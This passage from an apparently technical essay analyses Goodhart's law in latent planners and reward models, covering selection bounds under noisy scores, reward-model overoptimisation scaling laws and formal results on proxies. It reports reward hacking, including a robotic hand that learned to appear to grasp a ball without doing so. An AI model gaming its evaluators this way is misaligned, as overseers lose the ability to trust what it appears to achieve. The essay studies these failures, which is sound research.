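$$s^2 = \frac{k\,(N/k - 1)^2 + (N-k)}{N} = \frac{N}{k} - 1.$$

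With 256 plans, choosing the best 64 gives $s = \sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7, and choosing only the best one gives $s = \sqrt{255}$, or about 16. CEM's usual choice of 30 elites from 300 candidates gives $s = 3$ for a single pass.

Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the errors have standard deviation 0.5. The best 64 plans score on average about 1.27 above the mean. Errors can account for at most 0.5 × 1.73 = 0.87 of that, which leaves a true gain of at least 0.40. The single best plan scores about 2.8 above the mean, but errors can account for as much as 8, so its true value could be 5.2 below the mean. Adding candidates lowers this worst case further, because $s$ grows roughly with the square root of their number and the best score grows much more slowly.

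The worst case requires errors on exactly the plans the planner favours. Independent random errors do far less damage, but a search for high scores tends to find plans whose scores are too high.

The apparent gain is at most $\hat\sigma s$, where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores, so by the same inequality the guaranteed gain is at most $(\hat\sigma - \sigma_e)s$. If the errors vary as much as the scores do, no choice of weights guarantees an improvement. If they vary less, the best guarantee comes from ignoring plans that score below some threshold and weighting the rest in proportion to how far their scores exceed it.

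The algebra also applies to a latent planner if $J$ is the negative of the real-outcome cost and $e$ is the negative of the prediction error. But it describes one choice from a fixed set of plans, while CEM draws new candidates around its elites on every pass, and the errors may be larger for those candidates.

Applying the rule requires an estimate of $\sigma_e$ on the planner's own proposals. Bakshi and Bose estimated it by ranking 100 pairs of proposals and counting how often the network's ranking matched theirs. When they ranked the pairs by true return, the planner succeeded in every run on the drawer and plate-slide tasks, and with synthetic labels it kept 86% to 94% of the cloned policy's return. In the synthetic-label case, the rule prevented harm but did not improve on the policy. With the network trained on human labels, the planner did not search.

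Rankings by people were less dependable. The drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs when the person who labelled the training clips also ranked the 100 pairs, compared with all 10 when the other person ranked them. A labeller cannot expose a mistake that the network learned from their own labels. New labels on the planner's own behaviour helped more. The return under hard search rose from 504 to 834 when half of the 500 synthetic labels on the drawer came from episodes the planner produced.

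### Over-optimised reward models

The robot experiment builds on earlier work with language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and which developers use to train chatbots. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, then optimised answers against a small model and checked them with the gold one.

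They used two methods. In *best-of-n*, a language model writes $n$ answers and the small reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes to produce answers with higher scores. For both methods, $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from where it started. The gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

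with separate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. The score rises at first and then falls. For best-of-n, the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. The experimenters chose that formula from results with up to 1,000 answers per question, and it went on to predict results with up to 60,000.

Leo Gao and colleagues attribute the two terms to different variants of Goodhart's law. Regressional effects make the initial slope $\alpha$ shallower than one would expect from the small model's own score. These effects cannot explain the later fall, because with independent normal errors the gold score would keep rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal effects, such as when a reward model has learned to favour long answers and still favours them when extra length no longer improves the answer. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so their scores remained more reliable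 under optimisation.

Bakshi and Bose fitted a curve of the best-of-n form to their robot results. On the two walkers, the true return peaked at a $d$ of about 1.2 and 1.0. On the drawer and plate-slide tasks with 500 labels, it fell from the start, while on the window task it kept rising. The initial slope on the drawer task became positive at about 1,200 labels.

### When a proxy becomes useless or harmful

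In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form occurs depends on how often the discrepancy between proxy and goal is very large, which is described by the tail of its distribution. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are much more common than in a normal one.

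Their proofs assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop that assumption. They write the proxy as $M = G + \xi$, with $G$ the goal and $\xi$ the discrepancy, and ask what happens to $G$ among cases where $M$ exceeds a threshold $m$, as $m$ grows. They define four outcomes:

- **No Goodhart effect:** the proxy stays informative, and the goal approaches its maximum.
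- **Benign:** the correlation between proxy and goal disappears, but the goal still approaches its maximum.
- **Weak:** the goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
- **Strong:** the goal falls to its minimum.

If $G$ and $\xi$ are jointly normal, with variances $a$ and $b$, covariance $c$ and $a > b$, the outcome is benign:

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m] \sim \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\, m.$$

With $c = 0$, the fraction reduces to $a/(a+b)$, the same formula that gave the real share of a difference in predicted cost. Yet among cases above the threshold, the correlation between proxy and goal shrinks towards zero. A proxy can therefore be useful in the earlier rounds of selection but almost useless for choosing among the candidates that remain, much as latent distance was on PushT once CEM had narrowed its candidates.

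Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a strong case. The goal follows an exponential distribution, the discrepancy has a heavy tail, and large discrepancies tend to occur where the goal is small. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m] \sim \left(\frac{\eta}{m}\right)^{b-1},$$

where $\eta$ is the smallest possible discrepancy and $b$ now sets how quickly the tail thins out. With $\eta = 1$ and $b = 3$, a threshold of 10 leaves an expected goal value of about 0.01. A lighter tail, with $b = 4$, leaves only 0.001. Within this construction, lighter tails make matters worse, so the way in which errors and goal values occur together can matter as much as the size of the errors.

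These formulas describe a proxy that can grow without limit, but a latent distance cannot fall below zero. A planner's success therefore depends on how many of the plans with predicted distances near zero reach the goal. In the U-shaped corridor with the faulty prediction, hardly any do, and this can happen without a heavy tail.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how many bits about the true objective a proxy must contain before a highly capable agent can maximise it safely, and they find conditions under which the number is impractically large. They also prove that, however few bits are available, some proxy improves on uninformed behaviour if the agent optimises it only to a limited extent. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". The Wall results broadly match it, since a moderate search there beat both a very short one and a very long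 one. The paper's main theorem about bits, however, assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. This assumption fits navigation poorly, because neighbouring positions usually have similar values.

### Where the parallel ends

A latent planner in a simulator has a true objective that anyone can check. In TwoRoom, for example, the goal is to bring a dot within 16 pixels of a target. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that with general-purpose AI, nobody can locate in advance the point at which further optimisation becomes harmful, because people cannot write their real goal down as a formula. On Wall, however, Tian, Wen and Li could find that point by executing the plan after every pass, a test they say can start with about 50 problems.

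The simulator can also help locate the fault by serving as an oracle predictor. Doing the same for a reward model would require a person to judge every candidate, and a single CEM search has 9,000. Leo Gao and colleagues avoided that expense by using a gold model, but a gold model cannot reveal a difference between what people label as good and what they want. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball without actually grasping it. On Cube, a tester would detect this kind of failure by reading the cube's position from the simulator.

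Much of this advantage disappears on a real robot. You can still see whether a plan works, but each test takes time and may break something, and you can't run thousands of candidates from exactly the same starting state. The most dependable version of Bakshi and Bose's repair has the same limitation, because it ranks the 100 pairs by their true return, which only the simulator can supply.
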